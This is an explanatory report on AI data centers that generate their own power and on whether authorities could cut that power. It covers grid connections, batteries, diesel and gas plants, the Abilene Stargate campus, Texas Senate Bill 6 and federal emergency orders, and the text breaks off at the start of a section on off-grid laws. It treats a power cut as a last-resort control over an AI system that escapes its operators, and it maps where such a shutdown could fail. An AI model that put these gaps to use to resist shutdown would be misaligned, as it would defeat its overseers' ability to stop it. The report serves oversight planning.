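# On-site power generation at AI data centers and what it means for cutting their power

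## How a data center gets its power and what it takes to cut it

A data center is a building or campus full of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Most data centers buy their electricity from the public grid and keep batteries and diesel generators on site for outages. The campuses that companies now build to train and run AI models draw far more power than older ones. *Large Loads*, a report by Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) for the Energy Systems Integration Group, puts the big new loads at 500 megawatts (MW) to 1.5 gigawatts (GW) per site. According to Power Magazine, developers want that power within a year or two, but utilities typically tell them to wait three to five years. So some developers are building their own power plants next to the computers, or putting the computers next to an existing plant.

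That shift matters for AI safety because people who worry that an AI system might escape its operators' control often name a power cut as the last resort. A power cut doesn't depend on the system's software behaving as intended. At a site that runs on grid power, the utility can open a breaker, but a campus that generates its own electricity may have no utility to call. That raises the questions of who could cut the power, under what authority, with what equipment and how fast, and whether anyone outside the site could do it without the people inside. The discussion starts with ordinary grid-fed data centers, because cutting the power is already harder there than it sounds.

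### From the substation to the chip

Power arrives at high voltage and is stepped down several times. The typical 100 MW site that the engineering firm HDR describes has a substation, preferably with two independent feeds from the utility. Transformers there lower the voltage to a medium level, around 11 to 15 kilovolts in a Google design that Meier and colleagues describe. Switchgear, the cabinets of breakers and switches that route the current, then distributes the power across the campus to many load centers. Each load center runs at 480 volts and feeds about 3 MW of servers, cooling and network equipment. In the rack, a power supply converts the alternating current to direct current at 54 volts, which the servers use to power their chips.

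Most designs have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) between the load center and the rack. Its batteries power the computers for minutes while another source starts. The most common type converts the grid's alternating current to direct current and then back again, with the battery connected between the two stages. If the grid voltage collapses, the first stage shuts down and the already connected battery supplies the second stage within milliseconds.

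The batteries can sit in one big unit or in many small ones. In its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, compares central units of 2 to 5 MW with units of 3 to 4 kW inside each rack. Google favors the small ones. *How we got to 100 million cells* (Peabody and Sizikov, 2025) explains that the company's rack batteries bridge the gap when a site switches between power sources and, if both the main and the alternate source stay down, keep the machines running long enough for a clean shutdown.

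The next layer is the generators. In the Google design they connect at the medium-voltage switchgear, upstream of the batteries, so once running they feed the same transformers and racks that the grid fed. Some sites combine the two layers in a diesel rotary UPS, where a flywheel keeps a generator turning until a clutch connects a diesel engine.

Opening the utility breaker cuts off grid power but may not keep the computers off. The diesel generators connect downstream of that breaker, so they can restore power to everything from the medium-voltage switchgear down.

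### What happens when the grid goes away

Accidents provide the best evidence of how data centers respond to grid disturbances. On the morning of July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia, where data centers cluster. PJM, the region's grid operator, reported that about 3,800 MW of large loads dropped off the grid in two waves and switched to their own backup supplies. It was the largest such event PJM had seen.

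Very little should have changed inside the buildings. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data center power at Amazon Web Services, says that a switch operates in a fraction of a cycle, the batteries pick up the load, the generators receive a start signal, and the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". This account describes equipment working as designed and is not a survey of the sites involved, but it fits what PJM measured from outside.

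NERC's review covers a smaller event on July 10, 2024, when about 1,500 MW of data centers left the grid after a line fault. The data centers' own protective controls disconnected them, not utility equipment. Many had a scheme that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moves the site to backup power until someone switches it back by hand. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours that evening, although nobody had ordered the data centers to disconnect.

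How long a site can keep this up depends on the charge in its batteries and the fuel in its tanks. Meier and colleagues, drawing on a 2020 source, list common battery runtimes of 1 to 2 minutes at hyperscale sites (very large sites, typically with a single customer), 5 minutes at cloud sites and sites that rent space to many tenants, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites with financial customers. Elsewhere the same report gives a range of a few seconds to tens of seconds, so the batteries in some buildings may last less than a minute.

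Estimates for the diesel run from half a day to four days:

- Mission Critical, a trade magazine, reported some years ago that the Uptime Institute, which rates data centers for reliability, had set a minimum of 12 hours of fuel.
- Microsoft's *Datacenter fuel safety and sustainability fact sheet* (2022) gives up to 48 hours for the company's own sites.
- Power Magazine gives a day, or up to 72 hours in some cases.
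- Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom* gives up to 96 hours.

All of these times assume no refueling. Trucks can deliver more fuel, so how long a data center can run without the grid depends on deliveries as much as on storage. The accidents in Virginia didn't test this, because the data centers could return to grid power.

Meier and colleagues write that AI training centers typically do without a UPS for their computers, because the batteries would cost more than the work lost in a power failure. A training run saves its state at intervals, in snapshots called checkpoints, and after a failure it can resume from the last one, losing only what it had computed since. Microsoft writes in *Infinite scale* (2025) that the grid supply at its Fairwater site near Atlanta is reliable enough that it can forgo both on-site generation and UPS systems for its GPUs, the processors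 that do most of the computing in AI.

If Fairwater Atlanta lost its grid connection, its GPUs should therefore stop almost immediately. Microsoft mentions energy storage on the site, but for smoothing out swings in demand, not for backup. Data centers can usually keep running without the grid, but this one is an exception, and it is the kind of site people have in mind when they talk about pulling the plug. If a developer added a gas plant and batteries to such a site, it could keep running too.

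Even an instant power cut halts an AI system without erasing it, because the checkpoints survive in storage. It also stops only the computers at one site. Microsoft has linked the Atlanta site by a dedicated network to a sister site in Wisconsin and to its older supercomputers, so that large jobs can use more than one campus.

### Six terms for where the power comes from

The industry uses half a dozen terms for these arrangements, not always consistently. The terms describe different things, and several can apply to the same power plant.

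Generation is *behind the meter* when it supplies a site directly, on the customer's side of the utility's meter, even if the site also has a grid connection. Latitude Media lists many such plans from 2025, including up to 300 MW of gas generation and batteries at two data centers that Prometheus Hyperscale is building in Texas.

An *off-grid campus* has no connection to the public grid. The developer Joule has announced one in Utah with 1.3 GW of its own generation. In *island operation*, a site is temporarily disconnected from the grid and runs on its own sources. The Virginia data centers were in island operation on July 22, 2026, while they ran on backup, but were ordinary grid customers before and after. The two terms are easily confused. Latitude Media, for example, describes the Utah campus as "fully islanded." The distinction matters for cutting power because a site in island operation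 still has a utility with a breaker, even if opening it has no effect while the site runs on its own sources.

A *microgrid* is a site's own generators, batteries, loads and controls, which can run together as one small power system. A data center is planned in Shackleford County, Texas, for Stargate, OpenAI's construction program. A fact sheet on the project describes a gas-fired microgrid built around reciprocating engines.

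*Co-location* means placing a data center beside a power plant and wiring it to that plant. In Texas, the developer Crusoe has paired a data center load with the Goodnight wind farm. White & Case, a law firm, reports the condition that the state's utility commission attached: when the grid operator gives the instruction in a transmission emergency, the load must disconnect fully from the grid, with at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". (Data center people also use the word for renting space in a shared building. Meier and colleagues warn their readers about the two senses, and only the power plant sense applies from here on.)

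*Bridge power* is on-site generation that supplies a data center only until it gets a grid connection. International Electric Power's planned 944 MW gas plant for a data center in Pennsylvania looks like an example, since Latitude Media reports that it will avoid connecting to PJM for now. It is sometimes unclear until later whether a plant is a bridge, because a site that never gets its connection is an off-grid campus.

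### Four questions, and the answers for a grid-fed site

The same four questions apply to every case that follows:

1. Who has the authority, the legal right to order a cut?
2. What is the actuator, the breaker, valve or control that physically carries out the order, and who can reach it?
3. What is the ride-through time, or how long do the computers keep running after they lose one of their supplies?
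4. Which other sources stay on?

The third term, "ride-through," here means how long the computing lasts, and the Virginia data centers did well by that measure. Grid engineers use the same term for a load's ability to stay connected to the grid during a voltage dip, which those data centers failed to do.

Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, covers data centers and other loads of 75 MW or more that connect to the state's grid from January 2026. Utility Dive reports that the law lets utilities disconnect them during "firm load shed", the involuntary cuts that grid operators order when supply can't meet demand. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* adds that the requirement applies to non-critical loads served at transmission voltage, which would exclude a hospital but not a typical AI campus. The legal ground for disconnection is stress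 on the grid, not what the computers are doing.

When authorities want a data center off the grid, they don't necessarily want its computers to stop. A House committee's version of the Texas bill, the Texas Legislature's *C.S.S.B. No. 6*, would have let the grid operator direct the utility to make a customer either start its backup generators or reduce its load. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) records a similar federal measure from January 2026, during Winter Storm Fern, when an emergency order authorized PJM to direct backup generators at data centers to run as a last resort. Under that order, data centers would have switched from the grid to diesel and could have kept computing. Bisnow's *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power* reports that grid operators never had to call on the data centers in PJM or Texas.

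A grid-fed site has an external cut-off, meaning an actuator that somebody can operate from outside without the help of the site's staff. The utility can open the breakers on its own lines (both lines, if there are two feeds). The Texas law also makes shutoff equipment a condition of connecting to the grid. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes it as a power to disconnect remotely and uses the popular name, "kill switch". The name overstates the effect, because the switch cuts off the grid supply but not the generators.

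The generators and their switchgear are inside the site's fence, and the site's staff run them. There are also many of them; Latitude Media counts 93 at one Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, at 2.5 MW each, or about 230 MW in total. As these accounts describe them, neither the Texas law nor the federal order, which was about turning generators on, gives an outsider a way to turn them off.

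An ordinary site's ride-through time is close to zero without a UPS or generators. It is minutes with batteries alone or if the generators fail to start, and half a day to four days with generators running, or longer if fuel keeps arriving. A campus that burns piped gas has no comparable tank to run down, so its ride-through time has to be estimated differently.

The batteries and diesel generators therefore stay on after a grid cut, and both belong to the operator. If the operator cooperates, they aren't much of an obstacle, because staff can shut the servers down in an orderly way and leave the generators off. If the operator refuses or can't act, the data center may take days to lose power after the utility opens its breaker.

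## How many AI campuses generate their own power

By November 2026, data centers in the United States had about 5 GW of their own gas-fired generation running, and developers had announced more than twenty times as much. These gas plants run every day, unlike the diesel generators that grid-fed sites keep for outages. Some supply campuses that have no utility connection, so their power can't be cut by opening a utility breaker.

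### Why developers build their own plants

AI campuses generate their own power mainly because of the wait for a grid connection. Michael Thomas writes in *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 survey by his data company, Cleanview, that a connection can take seven years in the part of Virginia where data centers cluster. In Texas, large customers waiting to connect had asked for about 226 GW by November 2025, nearly four times as much as at the end of 2024.

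Waiting costs a lot of money. Thomas estimates that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million per megawatt per year. In one contract he cites, Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, which rents out computing, $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt per year. A power plant for a gigawatt of computers costs about $5 billion, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. At Thomas's rates, the data center would take in that much in five or six months. Holbrook and colleagues estimate 20 days because they count what an AI company earns by selling its models' output, which is far more than the rent on the machines.

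Developers can also get permits for on-site plants and build them without approval from a utility or grid operator, according to Business Report's *Data centers need power now. Natural gas is filling the gap*. Thomas suggests that Senate Bill 6, the Texas law that exposes large grid customers to disconnection, may have sped up the trend in that state, though his only evidence is the timing. If he is right, the law has encouraged some data centers to avoid its disconnection rules by generating their own power.

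### The counts

Several organizations count these projects, and most of them sell the data. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, first published in February 2026, draws on permits and equipment deals because press releases only show what developers say they will build. The June edition added satellite images. Khaleej Times' *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026) includes an update from August. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* advertises a tracker that the firm launched in October and updates daily.

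BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research company, bases its count on permits, news reports and company announcements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Its latest total is in EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). SemiAnalysis counts only binding orders placed with manufacturers. Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit, tracks gas projects worldwide, and the website Human Progress quotes a news report on the nonprofit's US figures. MIT Technology Review published another total in November, which this report takes from a summary, Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Data Centers Turning to Off-Grid Gas Plants* (2026).

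| Date of count (2026) | Counted by | What it covers | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cleanview | 46 US data centers | 56 GW |
| March | BloombergNEF, in Bloomberg Law | 115 projects worldwide, gas only | 114 GW, plus 2 GW operating |
| June | Cleanview, in Thomas | 59 US data centers | about 90 GW, including 2 GW operating |
| Mid-year | Global Energy Monitor, in Human Progress | US gas capacity for on-site use at data centers | 189 GW |
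| August | Cleanview, in Khaleej Times | about 60 US data centers | 97 GW |
| September | SemiAnalysis, in Holbrook and colleagues | binding equipment orders for AI data centers | 75 GW |
| October | MIT Technology Review, in Newsroom America | more than 100 US gas plants | over 115 GW |
| November | BloombergNEF, in EconoTimes | gas plants worldwide | 181 GW, of which 165 GW in the US |

The estimates probably differ more because of their standards of evidence than because of geography, since over 90 percent of BloombergNEF's latest total is in the United States. BloombergNEF counts a project once a company announces it, while SemiAnalysis counts it only once someone has signed a contract for the generating equipment. Holbrook and colleagues dismiss much of what other analysts track as "speculative, baseless announcements".

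Cleanview also changed what it counted, from about 60 data centers in August to more than 100 gas plants in October, while the capacity rose much less. One campus can have several plants, so most of that jump probably comes from counting plants instead of campuses. (The MIT Technology Review total probably comes from the same tracker, since the article credits Cleanview for its figures on operating plants.) Some of the growth also comes from Cleanview finding 2025 announcements after the year ended. In February it attributed about 50 GW of announcements to 2025, and by June nearly 57 GW.

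A company that sells a market tracker benefits when the market looks big and fast-moving. Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned the research behind BloombergNEF's November numbers, and BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) argues for connecting data centers to the grid faster. A long list of planned gas plants supports that argument. These interests are a reason to trust the figures for running plants, which satellite images can confirm, more than the totals for planned plants.

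### What is actually running

Of the roughly 90 GW of on-site capacity, Thomas found only 2 GW operating in June, most of it from xAI's turbines in and near Memphis. Another 1.1 GW was under construction. Developers held permits for 36 percent of the total, and the remaining 60 percent was announcements and early plans. He expected about 3 GW to be running by the end of 2026. For the end of 2027, he estimated between 5 GW if delays were common and 13 GW if every project with a signed tenant finished on time.

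Those forecasts already look low. MIT Technology Review's article gives newer Cleanview figures of 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, so by November the industry had passed the year-end forecast and nearly reached the bottom of the range for 2027. Part of the increase may come from better counting, since Cleanview's October announcement mentions one of the largest operating plants, which had started up with almost no media coverage.

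The construction figure is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In June Cleanview classed 1.1 GW as under construction, counting only sites with work on the power plants themselves, and gave a separate figure of 7.8 GW for campuses where any part of the project was being built. In October it wrote that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, which would make it about 4.4 GW. The firm may have loosened its definition.

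Five gigawatts of generators also support less than five gigawatts of computers, because these totals mostly use nameplate capacity, the output a manufacturer rates a machine for, and sites install more than they need. Frontier, the Stargate campus in Texas with the gas-engine microgrid, will have 2.58 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The difference covers cooling and, presumably, many spare engines. If other sites have a similar ratio, 4.9 GW of generators would support around 2.7 GW of computers, close to the 3 GW that Holbrook and colleagues expect by the end of the year.

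How much of the rest will be built is very uncertain. Fortune (2026), reporting on BloombergNEF's data in August, warned of "phantom projects and long-shot pitches". Developers often pursue several sites but intend to build only one. The best-known stalled project is Fermi America's Project Matador in Amarillo, Texas. Fermi describes it as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images had shown no noticeable work there for months, because the company can't raise the money without a tenant. Thomas lists Matador at up to 17 GW and Joule's Utah campus, which also had no tenant in June, at 12 GW when complete. If the 90 GW total includes both at full size, these two campuses without tenants make up about a third of it.

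Holbrook and colleagues say projects get stuck this way because lenders want a signed customer, customers want a credible schedule, and the developer can't offer that schedule until lenders fund its equipment deposits. Permits also cause delays. Under its contract with Microsoft, Nebius delivers the computing in nine stages, seven of which depend on a gas plant that was still struggling to get an air permit in June. Equipment is scarce too. Global Energy Monitor found that two-thirds of US gas developers (not only those serving data centers) hadn't named a turbine maker, according to Truthout's *Data Center Boom Is Fueling an Expansion of Natural Gas Projects*.

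Human Progress quotes Thomas as saying that about 30 percent of proposed US gas projects have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 35 GW out of 115 GW would reach operation. But the rate is for gas plants in general, and data center developers have a much stronger financial incentive to build quickly. SemiAnalysis's figure of 75 GW in binding orders suggests a higher number, though buyers whose projects fail have begun to resell their turbines, so an order doesn't guarantee that the planned plant will be built.

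### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

Utilities usually buy large, efficient turbines that reuse their own waste heat. Some customers now have to wait until the early 2030s for one, and Thomas found only one on-site project that planned to use them. The others are buying smaller machines:

- *Gas turbines*, many of them derived from jet engines, make up about 46 percent of the equipment that Cleanview could identify.
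- *Reciprocating engines*, which work with pistons like a car's, make up about a third.
- *Fuel cells*, which turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it, make up about 14 percent.

These shares come from sorting Thomas's manufacturer totals by product. They cover about 27 GW of permitted or installed equipment, less than a third of the capacity in his survey.

Small generators are quicker to install, and a site with many of them can lose one without losing power. Meta's data center in El Paso, Texas, will have 813 generators of 450 kilowatts each. An order to cut power at such a site therefore has to cover something the generators share, such as the gas supply or the switchgear. Thomas writes that Caterpillar's engines start in under ten seconds without outside power. An engine plant can therefore restart soon after a stop if its gas is still on.

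Most of these plants come with large batteries to smooth out the power draw of AI training, which rises and falls faster than an engine or turbine can follow. The batteries could also keep the computers running for a while if the generators stopped. In Bowling Green, Ohio, the energy company Williams is building a 350 MW plant for Meta with batteries that store 678 megawatt-hours and can deliver up to 339 MW, slightly less than the plant itself. When full, they could deliver that much for two hours. In practice they would run out sooner, since batteries that smooth swings need spare room to absorb power, but they would still last far longer than the few minutes a UPS provides in an ordinary data center.

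### How much the campuses still depend on the grid

None of these counts divides the total into permanent off-grid campuses, bridge power and plants that run alongside a grid supply. Holbrook and colleagues offer a way to classify individual sites by their connection, and what a utility could achieve by opening its breaker depends on the class.

| Connection | What supplies the computers | Effect of opening the utility's breaker |
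|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | The grid, with generators as backup | The site switches to backup |
| Grid-parallel | The grid and the site's own plant | The site loses only what it was importing |
| Export-only | The site's own plant, which can sell its surplus | The site can no longer sell power but keeps its supply |
| Off-grid | The site's own plant | None, as there is no connection |

A grid-parallel site can be nearly independent of the grid. In one example, a 1,000 MW data center has 1,200 MW of its own generation and permission to import up to 250 MW. The utility could cut off at most a quarter of the site's supply, and none of it if the on-site plant is covering the full load.

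Thomas describes two very large campuses, Joule's in Utah and Monarch in West Virginia, as entirely off-grid. But the pattern he finds most striking is "behind the meter now, grid later". In El Paso, Meta's generators will run off-grid for five years, after which the local utility will probably seek to connect them to its system. Plans to connect later aren't always public. The Bowling Green plant's design has no grid connection, but the plant stands a few hundred feet from a large substation, and Meta has told local officials that it will pay for substations and transmission lines that benefit the data center.

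Vantage's data center in Sterling, Virginia, is already running on bridge power. The local utility told the company that a connection was many years away, so Vantage trucked in eight gas turbines with a combined 132 MW. Since September 2025 they have run day and night and supplied all of the site's electricity. Vantage plans to connect to the grid eventually, but until then the utility has no electricity supply to the site that it could cut off.

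Google is planning something similar on a larger scale in Armstrong County, Texas, where Holbrook and colleagues report 930 MW of off-grid turbines. The developer is Crusoe, and Thomas calls the site the Goodnight campus. He says Google has confirmed the partnership but hasn't publicly committed to buying the gas plant's output. Crusoe also has the arrangement with the Goodnight wind farm that requires a data center to disconnect from the grid in a transmission emergency. That requirement can't shut down computers that run on off-grid turbines, because they aren't connected to the grid.

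### Whether bridge plants stay once the grid arrives

Few sites have reached that point, so most of the evidence consists of forecasts and contracts. BloombergNEF expects that the economics may keep many plants running after a grid connection arrives, even though their owners meant them to be temporary. Some contracts also suggest long-term use, such as Williams's ten-year agreement with Meta in Bowling Green. Holbrook and colleagues name only one completed switch, at xAI's first Memphis site, where the generators became backup.

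Whether a plant runs all day or only in an outage matters a great deal for emissions, but it matters less for cutting a site's power, because the plant is on site either way. Thomas expects sites that join the grid to keep their gas generators as backup in place of the usual diesels, which last about four days at most without fuel deliveries. A former bridge plant on a pipeline could power the same computers for as long as the gas kept flowing.

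## Abilene, Texas: a campus with a grid connection and its own gas plant

The first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, has both a grid connection and a gas plant, but the plant is too small to run the whole site. Cutting the grid supply should stop most, but not all, of the computing.

Crusoe is building the campus for OpenAI and for Oracle, the cloud company that leases it. Its eight buildings will have a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. The first two were running by September 2025, and Crusoe (2026) expects to finish the other six by the end of 2026. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) describes the original power plan, which was a grid connection big enough for the full load, with batteries and solar panels behind the meter and gas turbines for backup.

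Permit documents give the gas plant a capacity of about 360 MW. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* reports that Crusoe built it in 13 months and finished in January 2026. Accounts of its purpose conflict. According to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*, Crusoe told reporters that the turbines would only provide backup power, but their permits allow continuous use. Oracle has also called the plant a backup. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a visit in 2025 that gas was being burned to run the data center, according to an Associated Press story that América TeVé ran in Spanish as *Microsoft asume expansión de centro de datos de IA en Texas*.

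The most recent account supports Altman's. *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) reports a September talk in which Chris Dolan, Crusoe's chief data center officer, described a 300 MW plant that supplements limited utility power while Crusoe waits for more grid capacity. So the turbines probably carry part of the everyday load for now and may become backup later. In a power cut, turbines that are already running can keep supplying their share, while idle ones typically need several minutes to start.

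### What happens when the grid connection opens

Crusoe doesn't appear to have published the sequence for Abilene, so this paragraph describes how a microgrid with turbines and batteries generally behaves. Suppose all eight buildings are running at full load, with 300 MW coming from the turbines and 900 MW from the grid, and the utility opens its breakers. Protective relays at the site detect the loss and open the site's own main breaker so the turbines don't feed power back into the utility's lines. The campus is now in island operation, with a quarter of the power it needs.

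The shortage shows up almost immediately as falling frequency. The generators spin in step with the 60 hertz (Hz) of the alternating current, and when the load exceeds what their engines can supply, they slow down. How fast they slow depends on the inertia constant, H, which is the number of seconds a machine could deliver its rated power from the energy of its rotation alone:

rate of fall in Hz per second = 60 × shortfall ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity)

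With an assumed H of 2 seconds, a 900 MW shortfall on 300 MW of turbines would make the frequency fall at 45 Hz per second. Generators typically disconnect to protect themselves at around 57 Hz, which the frequency would reach in less than a tenth of a second. Without help, the whole campus would lose power, including the part that the turbines could have supplied.

Batteries can prevent this because their electronics respond within a fraction of a second. They discharge into the campus network and hold the frequency steady while the rest of the site adjusts. Covering 900 MW for a minute takes only 15 megawatt-hours, so the batteries don't need to store much energy, but they must deliver a lot of power at once. Meta's planned batteries in Bowling Green, Ohio, will store 45 times that much energy but could cover only 339 MW of the gap, so the site would have to drop the other 561 MW immediately.

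Meanwhile the turbines increase their output if they have spare capacity. Once they reach their limit, only shedding load can balance the system, so the site's controls open breakers to one building after another until demand no longer exceeds supply. The operator sets the order in advance. The utility can therefore decide how much power the campus loses, but not which computers stop.

The wiring may be simpler than this. Lockwood, who publishes notes on large AI computing sites, writes that the gas plant will not be connected to the grid. That could mean the turbines supply their own group of buildings. If so, a grid cut wouldn't affect those buildings, and the grid-fed ones would lose power or switch to diesel.

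### How much computing 300 MW could support

When the campus is at full load, 300 MW is a quarter of what it needs. That is enough for two of the eight buildings, which can still do a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 the campus had 421 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 509,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch had not yet confirmed that buildings 5 to 8 were operating, so this was probably the equipment in the first four. Two buildings would then hold about 210 MW, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s.

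The share that survives a cut also shrinks as the campus fills up:

| Case | Full load | On-site gas plant | Share that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buildings running | about 600 MW | 300 MW | half |
| All eight buildings | 1,200 MW | 300 MW | a quarter |
| All eight, with the plant at its permitted capacity | 1,200 MW | 360 MW | 30 percent |
| Microsoft's campus next door | up to about 900 MW | 900 MW | all or nearly all |

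These figures leave out the 62 diesel generators that Floodlight counts in the permits. If they are 2.5 MW each, like the ones at Amazon's data center in Manassas, they add 155 MW, enough for about one more building while the fuel lasts. But they may be there mainly to power cooling and network equipment.

A training run that had been using all eight buildings would stop if only two could keep running. The operator could restart it from its last checkpoint on a quarter of the machines, at perhaps a quarter of the speed. Serving a finished model to users is easier to scale down, because each copy of the model needs only a small part of the campus.

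At the Microsoft campus, the power plant roughly matches the load. Crusoe plans two buildings there, each with 336 MW of computing equipment, along with a 900 MW gas plant and batteries. The first building should get power in mid-2027. The plant can supply the whole campus as long as cooling and electrical losses add no more than about a third to the 672 MW of computing. If the campus also has a grid connection and the utility disconnects it, the batteries would only need to smooth the switch to the plant, and no building would have to shut down.

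The original campus could also end up there. Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines of one model, nearly 1 GW in total, and Cleanview suggests most or all could be for Abilene. Crusoe hasn't said where they will go, and it has other gas plants to equip, including Microsoft's.

Someone, probably Crusoe, would have to shut down the turbines to stop the remaining computers. A state air-permit form, TCEQ's *Change of Name/Ownership* (2025), names the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association as the new owner of permitted equipment, and the association's contact has a Crusoe email address. Closing the gas supply is another option, discussed later with Project Jupiter in New Mexico. It might not be enough in Abilene, because Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists both natural gas and diesel as fuels for the turbine plant.

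### What an order under Senate Bill 6 would achieve

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 to deal with electricity shortages. One of its aims, according to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), is to protect households from outages by making large loads share the cuts. The law gives the authorities two ways to take a large load off the grid, but a site with its own generation may be able to keep running under either.

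The first is disconnection during firm load shed, for which new loads must have shutoff equipment before they connect. The final text of the law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, sets no 75 MW threshold for this requirement, although summaries, including Utility Dive's, often limit it to loads of that size or more. The threshold applies to the standards for new or expanded grid connections, and the state's utility commission can lower it.

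The equipment requirement covers only loads connected after December 31, 2025. Abilene's first two buildings were already running by then, so the requirement probably doesn't apply to them. The other six may count as new load or as growth on an existing connection, so it is less clear whether the requirement applies to them. Either way, the utility can open the breakers on its own lines.

Under the law, the utility curtails the load and must coordinate with the customer where feasible. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid in most of the state, ensures that the utility has a protocol for doing so. The law firm Pillsbury instead writes that ERCOT controls this "kill switch".

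The second is the choice between starting backup generators and reducing load, which the final law retained from the House committee's version. ERCOT can have the utility require a campus to do one or the other after ERCOT has used all its available market services except those that stabilize frequency. A campus that can power itself can comply by starting its generators and continue computing as before.

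This rule covers only backup generation that can't export to the grid and can serve at least half of the site's demand. Abilene's gas plant alone would cover 25 to 30 percent of the finished campus's demand. To bring the total to half, the 62 diesel generators would need to average 3.9 to 4.8 MW each, well above the 2.5 MW of the Manassas generators. The finished campus may therefore fall outside the rule, though the gas plant would have met the 50 percent test on its own when only four buildings were running. Microsoft's campus would easily qualify if its plant can't export to the grid.

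The commission still had to turn these provisions into detailed rules. It voted to publish a draft in March 2026, according to Boldt (2026), a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig. Mondaq's summary of the draft includes the 50 percent test and the choice between generating and curtailing.

A separate part of the law comes closer to reducing the computing itself. When a new large load connects behind the meter to an existing power plant that serves the grid, the commission can require the load to use less power during certain events, and can also require the plant to make its capacity available to the grid. The computers would then lose power so that other customers could have it. But this applies to plants registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators by September 2025, not to a plant that a developer builds for its own campus, as Crusoe did. Sites with no grid connection fall under other laws.

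### Federal orders to run generators

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the basis for the PJM order during Winter Storm Fern, also allowed a quick response in Texas. On January 24, 2026, ERCOT asked the Secretary of Energy for permission to direct customers to use their backup generators "instead of grid power" before any forced cuts (*Request for Emergency Order Under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act*, 2026). The Secretary signed the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* at 7:34 that evening. The order covered data centers and other large customers, exempted generators serving critical needs such as hospitals and 911 call centers, and expired after three days.

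ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) explains that ERCOT would contact the affected customers directly, so starting the generators would have been up to the people on site. The order didn't give anyone remote control of the generators. An amended order the next day let them exceed federal environmental permit limits.

The Department issued several more orders of this kind in 2026:

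- In May, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) gave PJM the same power for three days of unusual heat and let it call on utilities to help carry out the order.
- At the end of June, the Department issued another order for PJM during a heatwave and then extended it, as Kenney (2026), in *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups*, reports.
- From July 26 to August 3, an order covered the Southwest Power Pool, another regional grid operator. The American Public Power Association (2026) adds that the Department estimates there are more than 35 GW of unused backup generation nationwide.
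- In October, PJM received another order, described by Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*. It ran until October 16, and the Department's reasons included rising demand and the number of power plants that were due to be offline for maintenance, according to UA.News' *US DOE allows PJM to switch data centers to backup power*.

All of these orders let grid operators make generators run. Section 202(c) would be a poor basis for an order to shut down a generator or disconnect a customer, because it lets the Secretary require the "generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy", and each of those means producing or moving power. The Department's orders describe it as authority over the operation of generation, delivery and transmission resources.

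The definition of an emergency is more flexible. It centers on sudden demand and shortages, but the Department also cites "other causes" in its orders and has interpreted the power broadly. *DOE orders OUC's 465-MW coal unit in Florida to continue running* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Department kept a coal unit open partly to serve potential data centers, in a state that it acknowledged was at "normal risk". A Secretary might argue that a dangerous AI system is an emergency too. But even a court that agreed would have to decide that the listed powers to supply electricity include a power to order a stop.

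The 2026 orders apply to backup generators whether or not these are synchronized with the grid, so the Department already claims authority over equipment on the customer's side of the meter. The orders also limit the hours during which the generators may run under them, but these limits are meant to reduce pollution from generators that the orders themselves put into service. The limits don't establish a general power to turn off a plant that a company is running for itself.

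An indirect route looks more plausible. In a real shortage, the Secretary could order an on-site plant to send its output to the grid, and the computers would lose that power. The plant would need a connection that can export power, which Abilene's gas plant doesn't have if Lockwood is right about the wiring there.

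## The DATA Act and state laws for power plants off the grid

Utilities and their regulators have little authority over a campus with no grid connection. Since 2025, several states have passed laws that free some private power suppliers from utility regulation, and a bill in Congress would do the same at the federal level.

### Why utility regulators depend on the connection

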